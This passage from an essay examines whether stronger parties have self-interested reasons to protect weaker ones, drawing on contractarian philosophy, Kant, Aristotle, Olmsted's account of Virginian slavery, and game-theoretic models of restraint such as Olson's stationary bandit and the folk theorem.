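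Sugden and Eriksson each suggest how an inclusive rule might arise anyway. Sugden thinks it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". He adds that it would be inhumane to exclude workmates who, through no fault of their own, cannot meet the entry requirement. Eriksson suggests that during evolution it may not have been worth the effort to distinguish people who would never contribute from those who were injured or contributed in some other way. In the example with one vulnerable member, each able worker gains 0.1 a period from exclusion, so they would be worse off excluding anyone if they lost more than that by telling people apart. This helps to explain why people feel they should share with everyone. The explanation gives the vulnerable less protection when the difference is obvious, as Eriksson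 thinks it usually is with permanent and severe disability.

Without a contribution requirement, it is also unclear who belongs in the scheme. Vanderschraaf concluded that the real danger for his theory is being too inclusive, since it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf has brought in a moral assumption, that people need contribute only if they can, which selfish bargainers have no reason to accept. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for similarly building property rights into the starting point of the bargain.

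### Looking for a contribution

Perhaps few people have nothing to offer, and Eriksson considers several arguments for this. Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and contributed a great deal to physics. A wheelchair user is much less disabled in a town with ramps than in one with stairs, and rehabilitation enables some people to work. But selfish taxpayers would pay for ramps and rehabilitation only up to the value of the extra work, and some people would still be unable to do enough work.

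Other writers have tried to count more things as contributions. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Eriksson replies that nobody needs to be disabled to do that, and that disabled people vary in how trusting they are, like everyone else. Others would have reason to reward obedience to the law only in someone who could do damage by breaking it. Affection is a more plausible contribution, since nobody can obtain it by force, but Eriksson points out that a dependent person would then get food only by making a provider feel loved, while the provider could behave as badly as he liked and keep his own share. These arguments make protection more likely for some people, but not for those who are neither productive nor loved.

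The vulnerable may also get protection through people who care about them. The philosopher G. R. Grice argued in 1967 that young children have too little bargaining power to acquire basic rights of their own, but that many adults care about children and will insist on rules that protect them. Stemmer thought this would yield only patchy protection, because some adults don't care about children and would refuse to limit their own freedom. Eggers answers that a bargain can reflect interests that only some of the parties have. Two neighbors can trade cherries for pears without wanting the same fruit. Similarly, parents can offer childless people something else in return for a rule that protects children.

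Eggers makes a good point, and it improves the odds for anyone with determined friends. But it depends on giving the bargainers interests in other people's welfare, which Gauthier and Stemmer deliberately left out so that their arguments would also work on people without such feelings. The protection can also end, because, as Eriksson notes, a severely disabled person may outlive the parents who cared.

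Shane Courtland has tried to justify caring for the weak by self-interest alone. As Eggers reports it, he argues that strong people need other strong people to trust them, and that someone who mistreats the weak looks like a bad partner. Courtland cites evidence that violence towards animals is correlated with violence towards people. The need for trust might well deter open cruelty. The argument is weaker against neglect, since evidence about violence does not show that someone who declines to support disabled strangers is likely to cheat business partners. Potential partners may also have neglected the same strangers out of self-interest, in which case they have little reason to be alarmed.

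### Duties that come from dependence

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests depend on what we do, whether or not they can repay us. The more they depend on us, the stronger that responsibility is. On this principle, the squatter's dependence gives the landlord in the earlier example a reason to care for the squatter, which self-interest did not.

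Goodin argued from duties that most people already accept, such as the duty of parents to care for a child they did not plan. That duty is hard to square with the usual explanation of our special duties to particular people, which is that we took them on voluntarily, as we do when we sign a contract. Goodin thought dependence explained special duties better, and that it could also explain promises, because a promise leads someone to rely on the person who made it. If dependence is what matters, we must consider not only our families and business partners but also strangers we are in a position to help. This appeal to consistency can persuade someone who accepts the duties of a parent, but it gives Hobbes's Foole no reason to care.

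One objection is that Goodin's principle rewards people for making themselves unavailable. Suppose an elderly man has two daughters, one living next door and one who moved abroad years ago. When he falls ill, he depends mostly on the daughter next door, so most of the duty seems to fall on her, simply because she stayed. A powerful party could similarly avoid duties by making sure nobody comes to rely on it.

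Goodin replies that responsibility can belong to a group. If someone's welfare depends on what several people could do together, they all have a duty to organise help and then do their part. The daughter abroad may have to send money or take her turn in the summer. Several parties might also have helped Louis Hubble's sister in Indiana, including her former employer, and on Goodin's view none of them could excuse itself by pointing to the others. This shares the duty more fairly, but it depends on somebody starting to organise. Until somebody does, the daughter next door is still the one who can bring her father the dinner he needs.

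## Whether self-interest is the right reason to care for someone

A daughter might bring her father dinner because she loves him, because she thinks she owes it to him, or because she hopes to inherit his house, and he would get the same dinner in each case. Suppose that neglecting a weaker person always left the stronger one worse off. Some philosophers would still find something wrong with caring out of self-interest, though they disagree about what it is.

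### The honest shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. Where there is plenty of trade, a sensible shopkeeper does this because it is good for business. His customers get honest service, but Kant thought his honesty had no moral worth, because he held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is a duty.

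Kant also thought that honesty of this kind was unreliable. He wrote that a motive unrelated to morality will occasionally produce the right action, but more often the wrong one. He gave no evidence for "more often", and the problem disappears if the strong always benefit from caring for the weak. But the shopkeeper would still cheat the child if it were profitable. Kant similarly argued that someone who keeps promises out of prudence has to consider the likely consequences, and may sometimes find that breaking one would be very advantageous.

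Someone could accept all this and still not mind if the shopkeeper's motive lacks moral worth, since the child gets a fair price either way. The first premise is also open to doubt, because Kant applied it to kindness as well. He thought that people who help others because they enjoy making them happy deserve praise but earn no moral worth. His example of someone who does earn it is a man whose grief has left him unmoved by other people's troubles, but who makes himself help them anyway. By that standard, most loving parents earn no moral worth for their care either.

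H. A. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, objected to the argument from self-interest, not to the character of people who act on it. Someone who will lose by keeping an agreement asks why he should keep it. If we convince him that he will gain in the end, he becomes willing, like a patient who agrees to take medicine on learning that it works. But this doesn't answer his question, which was whether he ought to keep the agreement. Prichard's premises are that having an obligation is different from having a desire, and that proving an act is to our advantage can only make us want to do it. If he is right, showing that the strong benefit from caring for the weak cannot show that they ought to do so, however large the benefit.

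An ethical egoist would reject the first premise and say that what we ought to do is what benefits us. Prichard could not prove the egoist wrong, because he thought obligations cannot be proved. He thought we grasp them directly, as we grasp that a three-sided figure must have three angles, and that people who miss one have usually not thought enough about the situation. That is not much help against Hobbes's Foole, who has thought about it carefully. But the Foole also has to defend an assumption, because anyone who demands a selfish reason for every duty takes for granted that selfish reasons need no defence. David Schmidtz (2009), in *Self-Interest*, observes that people take the question "why be moral?" very seriously, while "why be prudent?" sounds like a joke.

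Prichard disagreed with Kant about how much motives matter. He held that whether an act is right has nothing to do with its motive, so a man who pays his bills because he fears the county court has still done what he ought. If Belden owed its applicants treatment, it gave them what it owed, whatever its managers' motives were. Prichard also argued that nobody can have a duty to act from a particular motive, because a sense of duty can lead us to do something but not to have a particular motive for doing it. The daughter may therefore have a duty to bring the dinner, but she cannot have a duty to bring it out of love.

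### The hospital visitor

A father whose daughter cares for him out of self-interest might still want her love. In the best-known example from Michael Stocker's *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You tell him he is a good friend, and he replies that he is only doing his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but the more he talks, the clearer it becomes that he means it. He came because he thought he should, or because he could think of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because of you.

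Smith behaves much as Kant recommended, but he is still a disappointment. He would be no better if he visited people because they tend to return the favour.

Stocker starts from the premise that a good life includes love and friendship, which consist partly in doing things for the other person's sake. Modern ethical theories give other reasons for doing so, such as duty, the general happiness or the agent's own good. People who act for those reasons will therefore miss some of the best things in life. If they act out of affection instead, their motives will not match what they believe to be valuable, a mismatch Stocker called schizophrenia. The problem is particularly awkward for enlightened self-interest, because friendship is one of the long-run benefits it counts as a reason to care for others. Someone who visits the sick in order to have friends can have them only if he sometimes visits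 for another reason.

Bernard Williams made a related point in *Persons, Character and Morality*, also from 1976. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A moral theorist might justify his saving her with a principle that permits it. Williams answered that a man who needed that principle as well as the fact that she was his wife would have "one thought too many". Williams was criticizing impartial morality, but a similar objection seems to apply to self-interest, since the wife would probably be no happier to learn that her husband had saved her partly for her salary.

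Williams's argument assumes that some relationships call for a direct response to the person, and that having a further justification undermines that response. The second premise is easier to dispute. A woman may take up tennis for her health but think only about winning once she is on the court. Similarly, a husband may have excellent selfish reasons for being married and think of none of them when his wife is drowning. But if he would let her drown as soon as those reasons no longer held, he would be a poor husband even if he never thought about them.

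Neither objection is very strong outside close relationships. Few workers expect the board of directors to love them, and most people would object to a fire officer who saved her friends first.

### Learning that the care was an investment

Suppose a man looks after his sick wife because he expects to need nursing himself in ten years, and she finds out. Aristotle's account of friendship in the eighth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes well what she has learned. He distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on good character. Friends who love each other's character wish each other well for the other's own sake, and their friendship lasts as long as they remain good. Useful friends part when the advantage ends, because they loved the profit and not each other.

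If caring for his wife always benefits a husband, he will not leave her. But once she knows his reason, she knows that her place depends on her remaining useful to him, and she may start to worry about her health for that reason as well as for her own sake. She also has to reconsider what he has already done for her. Aristotle described people who give as though to a friend but expect to get back as much or more, as if they had made a loan. He advised anyone who had accepted such a gift to repay it if possible, and in future to find out who is offering help and on what terms, so that they can refuse it. This advice is hard for a weaker partner to follow, because she may be unable to refuse help.

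Aristotle also expected more quarrels in friendships based on usefulness than in other kinds, because each side wants the better of the bargain. When the two are unequal, the more useful one thinks he should get more, and the needy one sees no point in having a powerful friend who gives him nothing. Aristotle thought both had a point, and proposed giving the stronger friend more honour and the weaker one more help. By that division, a husband who expects both admiration for his devotion and full repayment is asking for the weaker friend's share as well as his own.

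Whether self-interested care wrongs the person who receives it depends on what the carer led them to believe. In Book 9 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that people who fool themselves into thinking a friend likes them for their character have only themselves to blame. If the friend pretended, they have more reason to complain than a counterfeiter's victims, because what the friend faked is worth more than money. On this view, a company that openly offers treatment to fill its vacancies deceives nobody, but a husband who nurses his wife out of self-interest and tells her he does it out of love deceives her, even if the nursing is excellent.

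She also has a practical reason to prefer someone who doesn't calculate. Game theorists have modelled this preference in the envelope game, and experimenters have tested it by letting people choose between partners.

Aristotle's view of rulers reverses the argument from dependence. He wrote that a king, unlike a tyrant, looks to his subjects' advantage rather than his own. In his view, the king can do this because he already has everything he needs, though probably few kings have felt that they did.

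### The valuable slave

In the early 1850s the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted visited a tobacco planter in Virginia. The planter had hired Irishmen to drain some land, although he believed his slaves could do twice as much in a day. When Olmsted asked why he didn't use them, the planter replied that the work was dangerous and a slave's life was too valuable to risk. He had hired the Irishmen by contract, so if one of them died the loss would fall on somebody else.

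The planter was applying the argument correctly. He needed both groups of workers, but to replace a slave he would have had to buy another one. According to the argument, the strong should care for the weak because of what they themselves stand to lose, and ownership increases that loss. The argument therefore gave him a better reason to protect the people he owned than the people he hired, and no reason to stop owning anyone. Since owning people gravely wrongs them, a case for care that becomes stronger when one person buys another must be missing something.

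The protection was also conditional. Tobacco exhausted the soil, and the planter told Olmsted that he saw no reason to spare his fields as long as the crop earned him enough. Similar reasoning could have led him to wear out his slaves if tobacco prices had been high enough. Aristotle, who defended slavery elsewhere, called a slave a living tool and said that a tool gets some benefit from the person who uses it. He did not consider this benefit friendship, and he thought a master could be friends with a slave only insofar as the slave was a man.

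A defender of the argument might reply that slavery was bad for the slaveholders too, because forced labourers work poorly. Another Virginian farmer told Olmsted that he now did better with hired men, and that his Irish labourers did over 50% more digging and carting than any slaves he had known. The planter had said nearly the opposite about the Irish, so neither man's figures are very reliable. But even the farmer thought that free labour had only recently become cheaper. The price of slaves had risen a good deal in the previous ten years, and immigration had made hired men easier to find. An objection to slavery based only on cost would therefore not have applied in Virginia a decade earlier.

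The farmer had inherited slaves and freed them all because he had come to believe that it was wrong to hold anyone in forced servitude except for that person's own benefit. He did not do it to save money. He also knew of a master or overseer in his neighborhood who had whipped an enslaved man to death, so an owner's interest in his property did not always protect the people he owned.

The slavery objection defeats the argument as a complete account of what the strong owe the weak. Someone who already believes that nobody may own another person can still use the argument as a further reason for care, but that belief must rest on something other than self-interest.

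### Selfish reasons to become less selfish

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, thought that people see self-love and benevolence as opposed because they misunderstand self-love. In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) he described it as a general desire for one's own happiness. Happiness comes from getting particular things one wants, such as food, honour or the good of a friend, so a person with no desire except self-love would have nothing to be happy about. Wanting a friend to do well is therefore no more opposed to self-love than hunger is, and it often does more for a person's happiness than ambition does.

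This shows that the daughter can love her father and also be better off for it, but not that a daughter who cares for him out of calculation loves him. Someone might object that even the loving daughter really wants the warm feeling, as a hungry person wants to feel full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a parent who wants his children to prosper long after he is dead. He gives up things he needs now to make this a little more likely, and he will never have the satisfaction of knowing whether it worked.

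Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), went further and argued that self-interest can give us reason not to be guided by it. His example is Kate, a writer who cares more about her books than about anything else. She works until she is exhausted and often depressed. But if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be worse off. If each of us should aim at whatever is best for our own life, Kate should keep a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests. By the same reasoning, the husband could have a self-interested reason to love his wife and stop working out what he will get in return.

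Parfit, who rejected the self-interest theory on other grounds, did not think this made it inconsistent. His point also answers much of what Williams said, because the theory need not appear in the husband's thoughts. It answers Stocker less fully, because a husband who loved his wife and still believed the theory would think her welfare gave him a reason to act only when it improved his own life, but he would feel otherwise every day.

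Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, offers a way to resolve this split by pointing out that a person can have one reason for acquiring a motive and another for acting on it. Someone worried about his health may try to develop a taste for vegetables, and if he succeeds, he will eat them because he likes them. Similarly, a person may start caring about others for selfish reasons and then help them for their own sake.

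Schmidtz's selfish reason for caring about others is that our interest in ourselves is fragile. Once people are safe and have time to think, they want something to survive for, and caring about others gives them more to live for. But this works only if they come to care about others as ends in themselves. A man who keeps checking what he gets from his friends is still using them to serve his old purpose, so he hasn't gained a new one.

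Nobody can bring this about just by deciding to. Schmidtz thinks it usually happens through habit, because we control our actions and our actions gradually shape our characters. Prichard similarly said that we can have a duty to acquire courage, by doing things that will make us brave later, though we cannot have a duty to act from courage now.

Schmidtz's argument depends on what people are like, and he does not claim that it works for everyone. Some people might live full lives pursuing only selfish projects, and others go to war to have something to live for. He thinks that anyone who insists on universal reasons will probably end up with reasons that apply to nobody.

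### When the care stops paying

Care may not always benefit the person who gives it. The wife, for example, might develop dementia and never be able to nurse anyone. Schmidtz discusses a more sudden case, in which a soldier could save his comrades by falling on a grenade. If the soldier's concern for them was shallow, he may find that he can give it up, and he will learn something unpleasant about his past. If it was deep, he can no longer act as though he didn't care. He had accepted a small risk of having to die for his friends in exchange for years of friendship with people who mattered that much to him.

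This differs from the mistake Parfit found in Gauthier, who argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's threat-ignorer dies on the island without getting anything he wants, whereas the husband, if he has really come to love his wife, wants her to be comfortable and gets what he wants when he sits with her. He does so because he loves her now, and it no longer matters that learning to love her was once in his interest. She can rely on him in a way she could not while he was counting on her to nurse him.

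Dementia can last for years, however, and here Schmidtz offers her less. He says that it would be irrational for people who start with selfish ends to develop commitments that routinely lead to self-sacrifice. He also says that a burdensome act is a sacrifice only when someone gives up what he prefers for something he cares about less. So a husband who would rather be with his wife than anywhere else is not sacrificing himself by staying with her. But if habit can build a concern, it can presumably weaken one too, and a husband who finds reasons to be out most afternoons may eventually stop minding being away from her.

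The argument also doesn't specify whom the strong should care about. Schmidtz thinks we can respect everyone but have only a limited capacity for concern, and that our lives would be worse if we tried to care about the whole world. The Virginian planter could have found plenty to live for in his own family. Schmidtz's selfish reason for respecting people is that we want to deserve others' good opinion and our own. A planter whose neighbors also owned slaves could feel he deserved both without freeing anyone.

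## Game theory: when a stronger party gains by restraint

Self-interest can also restrain someone who never learns to care about anybody, if he expects to keep dealing with the people he could rob. Game theorists can calculate exactly how patient he must be.

Suppose a lord can take whatever he likes from a village every year. If he seizes everything, he gets S this year. The villagers then have fewer tools and animals, and little reason to produce what he will only take, so he gets a smaller amount, s, in each later year. If he restrains himself, he gets a moderate amount, T, every year, where S > T > s. His discount factor is δ.

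Receiving T every year forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + … today, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) derives the same condition for an AI far more capable than people, but the algebra applies to any stronger party.

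If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so the lord gains by restraint if his discount factor is at least 2/3. Changing T or s moves the threshold:

| Yearly take under restraint (T) | Yearly take after seizing everything (s) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.89 |

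The value of s depends on how well the lord can do after ruining the village. It is high if he can still force the villagers to work or can replace them, and low if they can leave. If s reaches T, no amount of patience will restrain him. Thompson shows that the same condition holds when people respond to plunder by moving to a rival's territory, so having somewhere good to go can protect them as well as the threat of ruin does.

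Even a perfectly patient lord only just meets the threshold of 2/3 if he faces a one in three chance of being overthrown each year. The calculation also assumes that the damage starts the next year and is permanent. By seizing everything, the lord gains 60 this year and loses 30 in each later year. If the village recovered after two bad years, he would lose at most 60, and the losses would come after the gain, so he would do better to seize everything however patient he was. If he could take 100 a year for five years before output fell, he would need a discount factor of about 0.92 to gain by restraint.

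### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson came to this problem by reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who ruled part of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of the roving bandit White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) tried to explain why people would prefer a warlord who stays and taxes them to bandits who rob them and move on.

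A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can come back for whatever he leaves. He takes a regular share and lets people keep the rest, so they have a reason to work and save. He forbids murder because it leaves him fewer people to tax, and he may pay for other things that make his subjects more productive. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. But a rancher keeps cattle for his own gain, and Olson expected the stationary bandit to increase his share until taking more would reduce his total revenue.

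Olson also expected this restraint to disappear when a ruler expected to lose power soon. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating anything worth more than that year's tax on it. A mill worth 500 that pays 50 a year in tax is fairly safe under a ruler who expects to reign for decades, but not under one who expects to be gone by the next harvest. He thought this gave subjects a sincere reason to say "long live the king", and to prefer a king with an heir.

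A ruler has what Olson called an encompassing interest when his stake in other people's output is so large that harming them lowers his own income. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending on a road as long as each extra pound adds at least three pounds to that income. He won't spend a pound that adds only two, although the country would gain from it.

### Sharing in the weaker party's fortunes

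A ruling group may also earn income in the economy it taxes. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority with such income takes less for itself than an autocrat would, and takes nothing if it earns enough.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a country produces 100 when there are no taxes, and that a tax rate of t reduces output to 100(1 − t) because people work less. A ruler who lives on taxes alone collects

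100t(1 − t)

This is largest where its slope, 100(1 − 2t), is zero, so he sets t at 1/2. Output falls to 50, and he takes 25 of it.

Now suppose that the rulers also earn a fraction F of all income left after tax. Their total income is

100[t(1 − t) + F(1 − t)²]

Setting the slope of this to zero gives 1 − 2t − 2F(1 − t) = 0, and therefore

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

The rulers' best tax rate is 1/3 if they earn a quarter of after-tax income (F = 1/4) and zero if they earn half.

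| Rulers' share of after-tax income | Tax rate they choose | Output | Rulers' total income | Everyone else's income | Share of their untaxed income that the others keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| A quarter | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 44% |
| Half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

If the group earning a quarter set the autocrat's tax rate of 1/2, it would collect 2.8 more in tax but earn 4.9 less in the market. The group earning half gains nothing from even a tiny tax. Its own members would pay half, so a tax that raised 1 would transfer only 0.5 from everyone else. The tax would also reduce output by 1, and the group would bear half of that loss. Even if its members don't like their subjects, they have no reason to tax them, because they can't make the others poorer without making themselves poorer too.

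Real governments have to raise some money, if only for courts and roads. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, gives an example in which nobody can produce anything without such public goods. A society that taxes only to provide them sets a rate of 25%, spends 144 on them and leaves its citizens with 432. An autocrat sets a rate of 50%, spends 64 on public goods, keeps 64 for himself and leaves the citizens with 128. The citizens are still better off than under anarchy, where they would have nothing, but they have 304 less than in the first society, while he gains only 64. With McGuire's figures, a ruling group needs to earn only a third of market income before it behaves like the society that taxes only to provide public goods.

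A large stake in the economy leads rulers to protect the weak only if the rulers pay the same tax rate as everyone else. McGuire also considers rulers who can tax another group separately, such as an ethnic minority, and finds that they tax that group exactly as an autocrat would. In the simple case above, if the group that earns half the income exempts itself and taxes everyone else at 50%, it gets 62.5 instead of 50, and the others are left with 12.5 instead of 50.

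In *Power and Prosperity*, a hostile review of Olson's last book, Woodruff (2001) adds that the argument doesn't require the rulers to be a majority. In a very unequal country, a handful of oligarchs could earn so much of the national income that they wouldn't benefit from extra taxes. Woodruff also points out that legal rules can protect the powerful and leave others defenceless, as the US Constitution did when it protected property but not property held by slaves or married women.

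### What the algebra leaves open

These models prove that restraint can benefit a ruler with no goodwill, and they show how patient he must be and how much his restraint must raise his victims' output. They cannot show that any actual ruler is that patient or has the goals the model assumes. Economists have looked for evidence in places such as eastern Congo, where armed groups have both raided villages and settled down to tax them.

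Olson's model may be wrong about what rulers want. His bandit maximises profit, as a firm does, and *Are stationary bandits better* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether that describes Stalin or Mao. Both controlled their territory securely, so the model would lead us to expect more restraint from them than from most rulers. Olson did allow for rulers who spend what they collect on armies and prestige. But a ruler who values obedience or an ideology more than revenue may accept a ruined harvest to secure either, and s is then a poor measure of what he stands to lose.

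A ruler may also endanger himself by making his country prosperous. Olson assumed that a ruler's policies do not affect how long he lasts, according to *Economic theories of dictatorship* (Debs, 2010). In practice, a dictator's replacement usually comes from his own government, and an official who has run a province well is an obvious candidate. A dictator can protect himself by moving officials between short, uncertain postings, as rulers did in Mughal India and in Mobutu's Zaire, but this harms the economy by turning the officials into roving bandits. Governing well may therefore lower a ruler's discount factor in the restraint condition by making his overthrow more likely.

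The prediction about tax rates did poorly in at least one rough test. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* compared 162 countries and estimated that a completely autocratic government in a country of average wealth would spend about 24.5% of national income, and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. Olson's theory suggests that the democracy should tax less. But the comparison doesn't separate schools and roads from money that rulers hand to themselves or their supporters, and it would miss whatever an autocrat takes without recording it as a tax. It counts against a simple reading of the theory, although it doesn't directly test whether rulers with a larger stake rob people less.

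### When other people are watching

In the cases so far, the strong party holds back because it wants something from the weak one. That motive doesn't protect Hume's feeble creatures, or a squatter whose landlord would be happy to see him go. But a strong party may also need others who are watching how it treats the weak, as Athens needed the neutral cities when it attacked Melos.

Medieval rulers wanted foreign merchants to come and pay taxes, but once the merchants had arrived, a ruler could seize their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds developed partly to make rulers' promises of protection believable.

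To see why a guild might have been necessary, suppose that 100 merchants visit a port, each paying 1 a year in tax and carrying goods worth 10, and that the ruler's discount factor is 0.8. One merchant's future taxes are worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 to him today. If he robs the merchant, he gets 10 instead of 1, so he gains 9 and loses 4, and the threat that the victim will never return is too weak to deter him. If all 100 stay away after a robbery, the ruler loses 400. If only ten are in port at any time, he can gain at most 90 by robbing them, so he leaves them alone.

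Something like this happened in Sicily around 1050. Avner Greif recounts in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* that the island's Muslim ruler charged a group of Jewish traders a 10% tariff, although Islamic law specified 5%. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge.

The people who stayed away from Sicily had all been overcharged, so they had a reason to act together. A boycott is harder to organise when the ruler abuses only a few merchants. In two attacks on the Genoese quarter in Constantinople, the attackers left other Italian merchants unharmed. News travelled slowly, and merchants could honestly disagree about whether a ruler had broken his word. Those he had not robbed also had a reason to keep trading, because with fewer merchants coming, each one's taxes became more valuable to the ruler and he had more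 reason to treat them well. Abusing some merchants could therefore make the others safer at the time when their support would have helped the victims most.

Greif thinks guilds overcame this by spreading news, calling embargoes and punishing members who broke them. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) disagree about the punishments and argue that a guild needed only the power to restrict its membership. Either way, the merchants needed an organisation that the ruler did not control, which outsiders who see a strong party mistreat someone often lack.

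Reputation can also work among people who rarely meet twice. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that someone's standing in a whole group can secure honest behaviour towards each member of it. Biologists and economists call a related pattern indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In a model by Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, helping costs the giver c and benefits the receiver b. People help anyone who has a good reputation or an unknown one, and refuse anyone known to be bad. If a person's reputation is known with probability q, and refusing to help someone good always earns a bad one, helping pays when

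qb > c

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, cooperation requires reputations to be known more than a third of the time. In the model, it doesn't matter if onlookers see only a fifth of what people do, because a reputation then lasts five times as long, on average, before a new observation replaces it. Cooperation suffers when a reputation fades to "unknown", since a person who has behaved badly can then get help like anyone else.

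But everyone in this model eventually needs help, and b is the help a person with a good reputation can expect. For a party so strong that it never needs help, b is zero and the condition fails even if everybody knows what it has done. Reputation can therefore give a strong party a reason to spare a victim whose help it doesn't need, but only if it needs help from onlookers. The onlookers must also see restraint as a reason to help. The Athenian envoys expected their subjects to see mercy as weakness, and if they were right, a record of sparing small islands would have harmed Athens.

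### Meeting someone stronger

A party that does not need the weak may still have reason not to exploit them, because it may later meet someone stronger who will treat it as it treated them. The Melians' warning to Athens was one case of this general argument.

Suppose you gain 10 more by exploiting a weaker party than by sparing it, but would lose 30 if a party stronger than you later exploited you. Let p be the amount by which exploiting the weak raises the chance of that happening. If the stronger party is about to arrive, restraint is worthwhile when 30p is at least 10, so p must be at least a third. If it will arrive in ten years and your annual discount factor is 0.9, the loss of 30 is equivalent to only about 10.5 today, so p must be at least 96%.

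For your restraint to help you, someone stronger must turn up, find out what you did, and treat you differently because of it. If they would exploit everyone they met, or spare everyone, your record would make no difference and p would be zero. Sparta, for example, spared Athens despite what Athens had done to Melos.

The stronger party also needs a reason to follow such a rule. It could exploit a weaker party, however kind that party had been, unless it feared that someone stronger still would hold this against it. If the strongest party knows that nobody is above it, it has no such fear and can exploit everyone. The party just below then knows that good behaviour won't save it, so it has no reason to behave well either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down. The rule can survive only if even the strongest party thinks it might meet someone stronger.

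Even then, a world in which the strong always exploit the weak is just as stable. If everyone stronger than you ignores your record, you gain nothing by being kind to those weaker than you. A universal rule of mercy might leave nearly everyone better off, but no selfish party can bring it about by showing mercy on its own. Vanderschraaf's convention of helping the permanently weak has the same problem.

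The rule also has to allow for justified punishment. If the strong are to exploit only exploiters, those stronger still must not count that punishment as a new offence, or whoever carried it out would be next. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes how models of indirect reciprocity handle this by judging an act partly by the recipient's reputation, so that someone who refuses to help a wrongdoer keeps a good name. Kim and Murase explain that rules that ignore the recipient's reputation cannot sustain cooperation. But the powerful can easily abuse an exception for punishing wrongdoers. A conqueror can usually find something in his victim's past to justify what he did, and the next conqueror may have no way to check it.

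It is also unclear which part of a party's record a stronger one would look at. A king may spare the cities he conquers but work his oxen to death. If he then meets someone as far above him as he is above the oxen, his mercy to the cities may not protect him, because the stronger party may judge him by how he treated the oxen.

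## Game theory: how little the weaker party may get, and when restraint ends

A lord who is patient enough to spare a village may still leave the villagers very little. Suppose he and the villagers together produce 100 a year. If they stop cooperating for good, he can get 10 a year from his own fields and they can get 5 by living in the hills. He could seize one whole harvest, but then the villagers would leave. The restraint condition implies that he gains by keeping to an agreed division if his discount factor is at least the villagers' share divided by 90.

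| Villagers' yearly share | Lord's yearly share | Lowest discount factor at which the lord keeps to the division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 94 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.56 |
| 85 | 15 | 0.94 |

All four divisions leave both sides better off than a break would, so any of them can last if the lord is patient enough. The least generous division is the easiest to sustain. Even a very impatient lord will keep to it, because he already takes 94 and would gain only 6 by seizing the rest.

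### What patience guarantees

The village is a simple case of the folk theorem. If both sides are patient enough, nearly any division that gives each of them more than its guaranteed minimum can be stable. This minimum is the most a party can secure when the other side does everything possible to keep its payoff low. Each side keeps to the deal because the other would punish a breach for long enough to wipe out the gain. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves this for players who care less about later payoffs than about earlier ones.

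The theorem therefore guarantees the villagers hardly more than the 5 they could get in the hills. It is just as consistent with their getting 85, since a repeated game "has many different equilibrium outcomes" (Rasmusen 1992). Which outcome they get depends partly on what everyone expects. If the villagers receive 6 and believe that the lord would wait out any strike, they have no reason to strike, because they would end up with only 5.

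One side can get a lasting bad deal even when neither is stronger. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated two players with the same payoffs and the same way of learning. Each adjusted how often to cooperate, depending on what the other had just done. When mutual cooperation was worth 3 to each player and cheating a cooperator was worth 5, some starting points led to a stable relationship in which one player cooperated more and earned less. The exploited player could not do better by changing its strategy alone. When mutual cooperation was worth 4.5, the players always ended up either cooperating fully or not cooperating at all.

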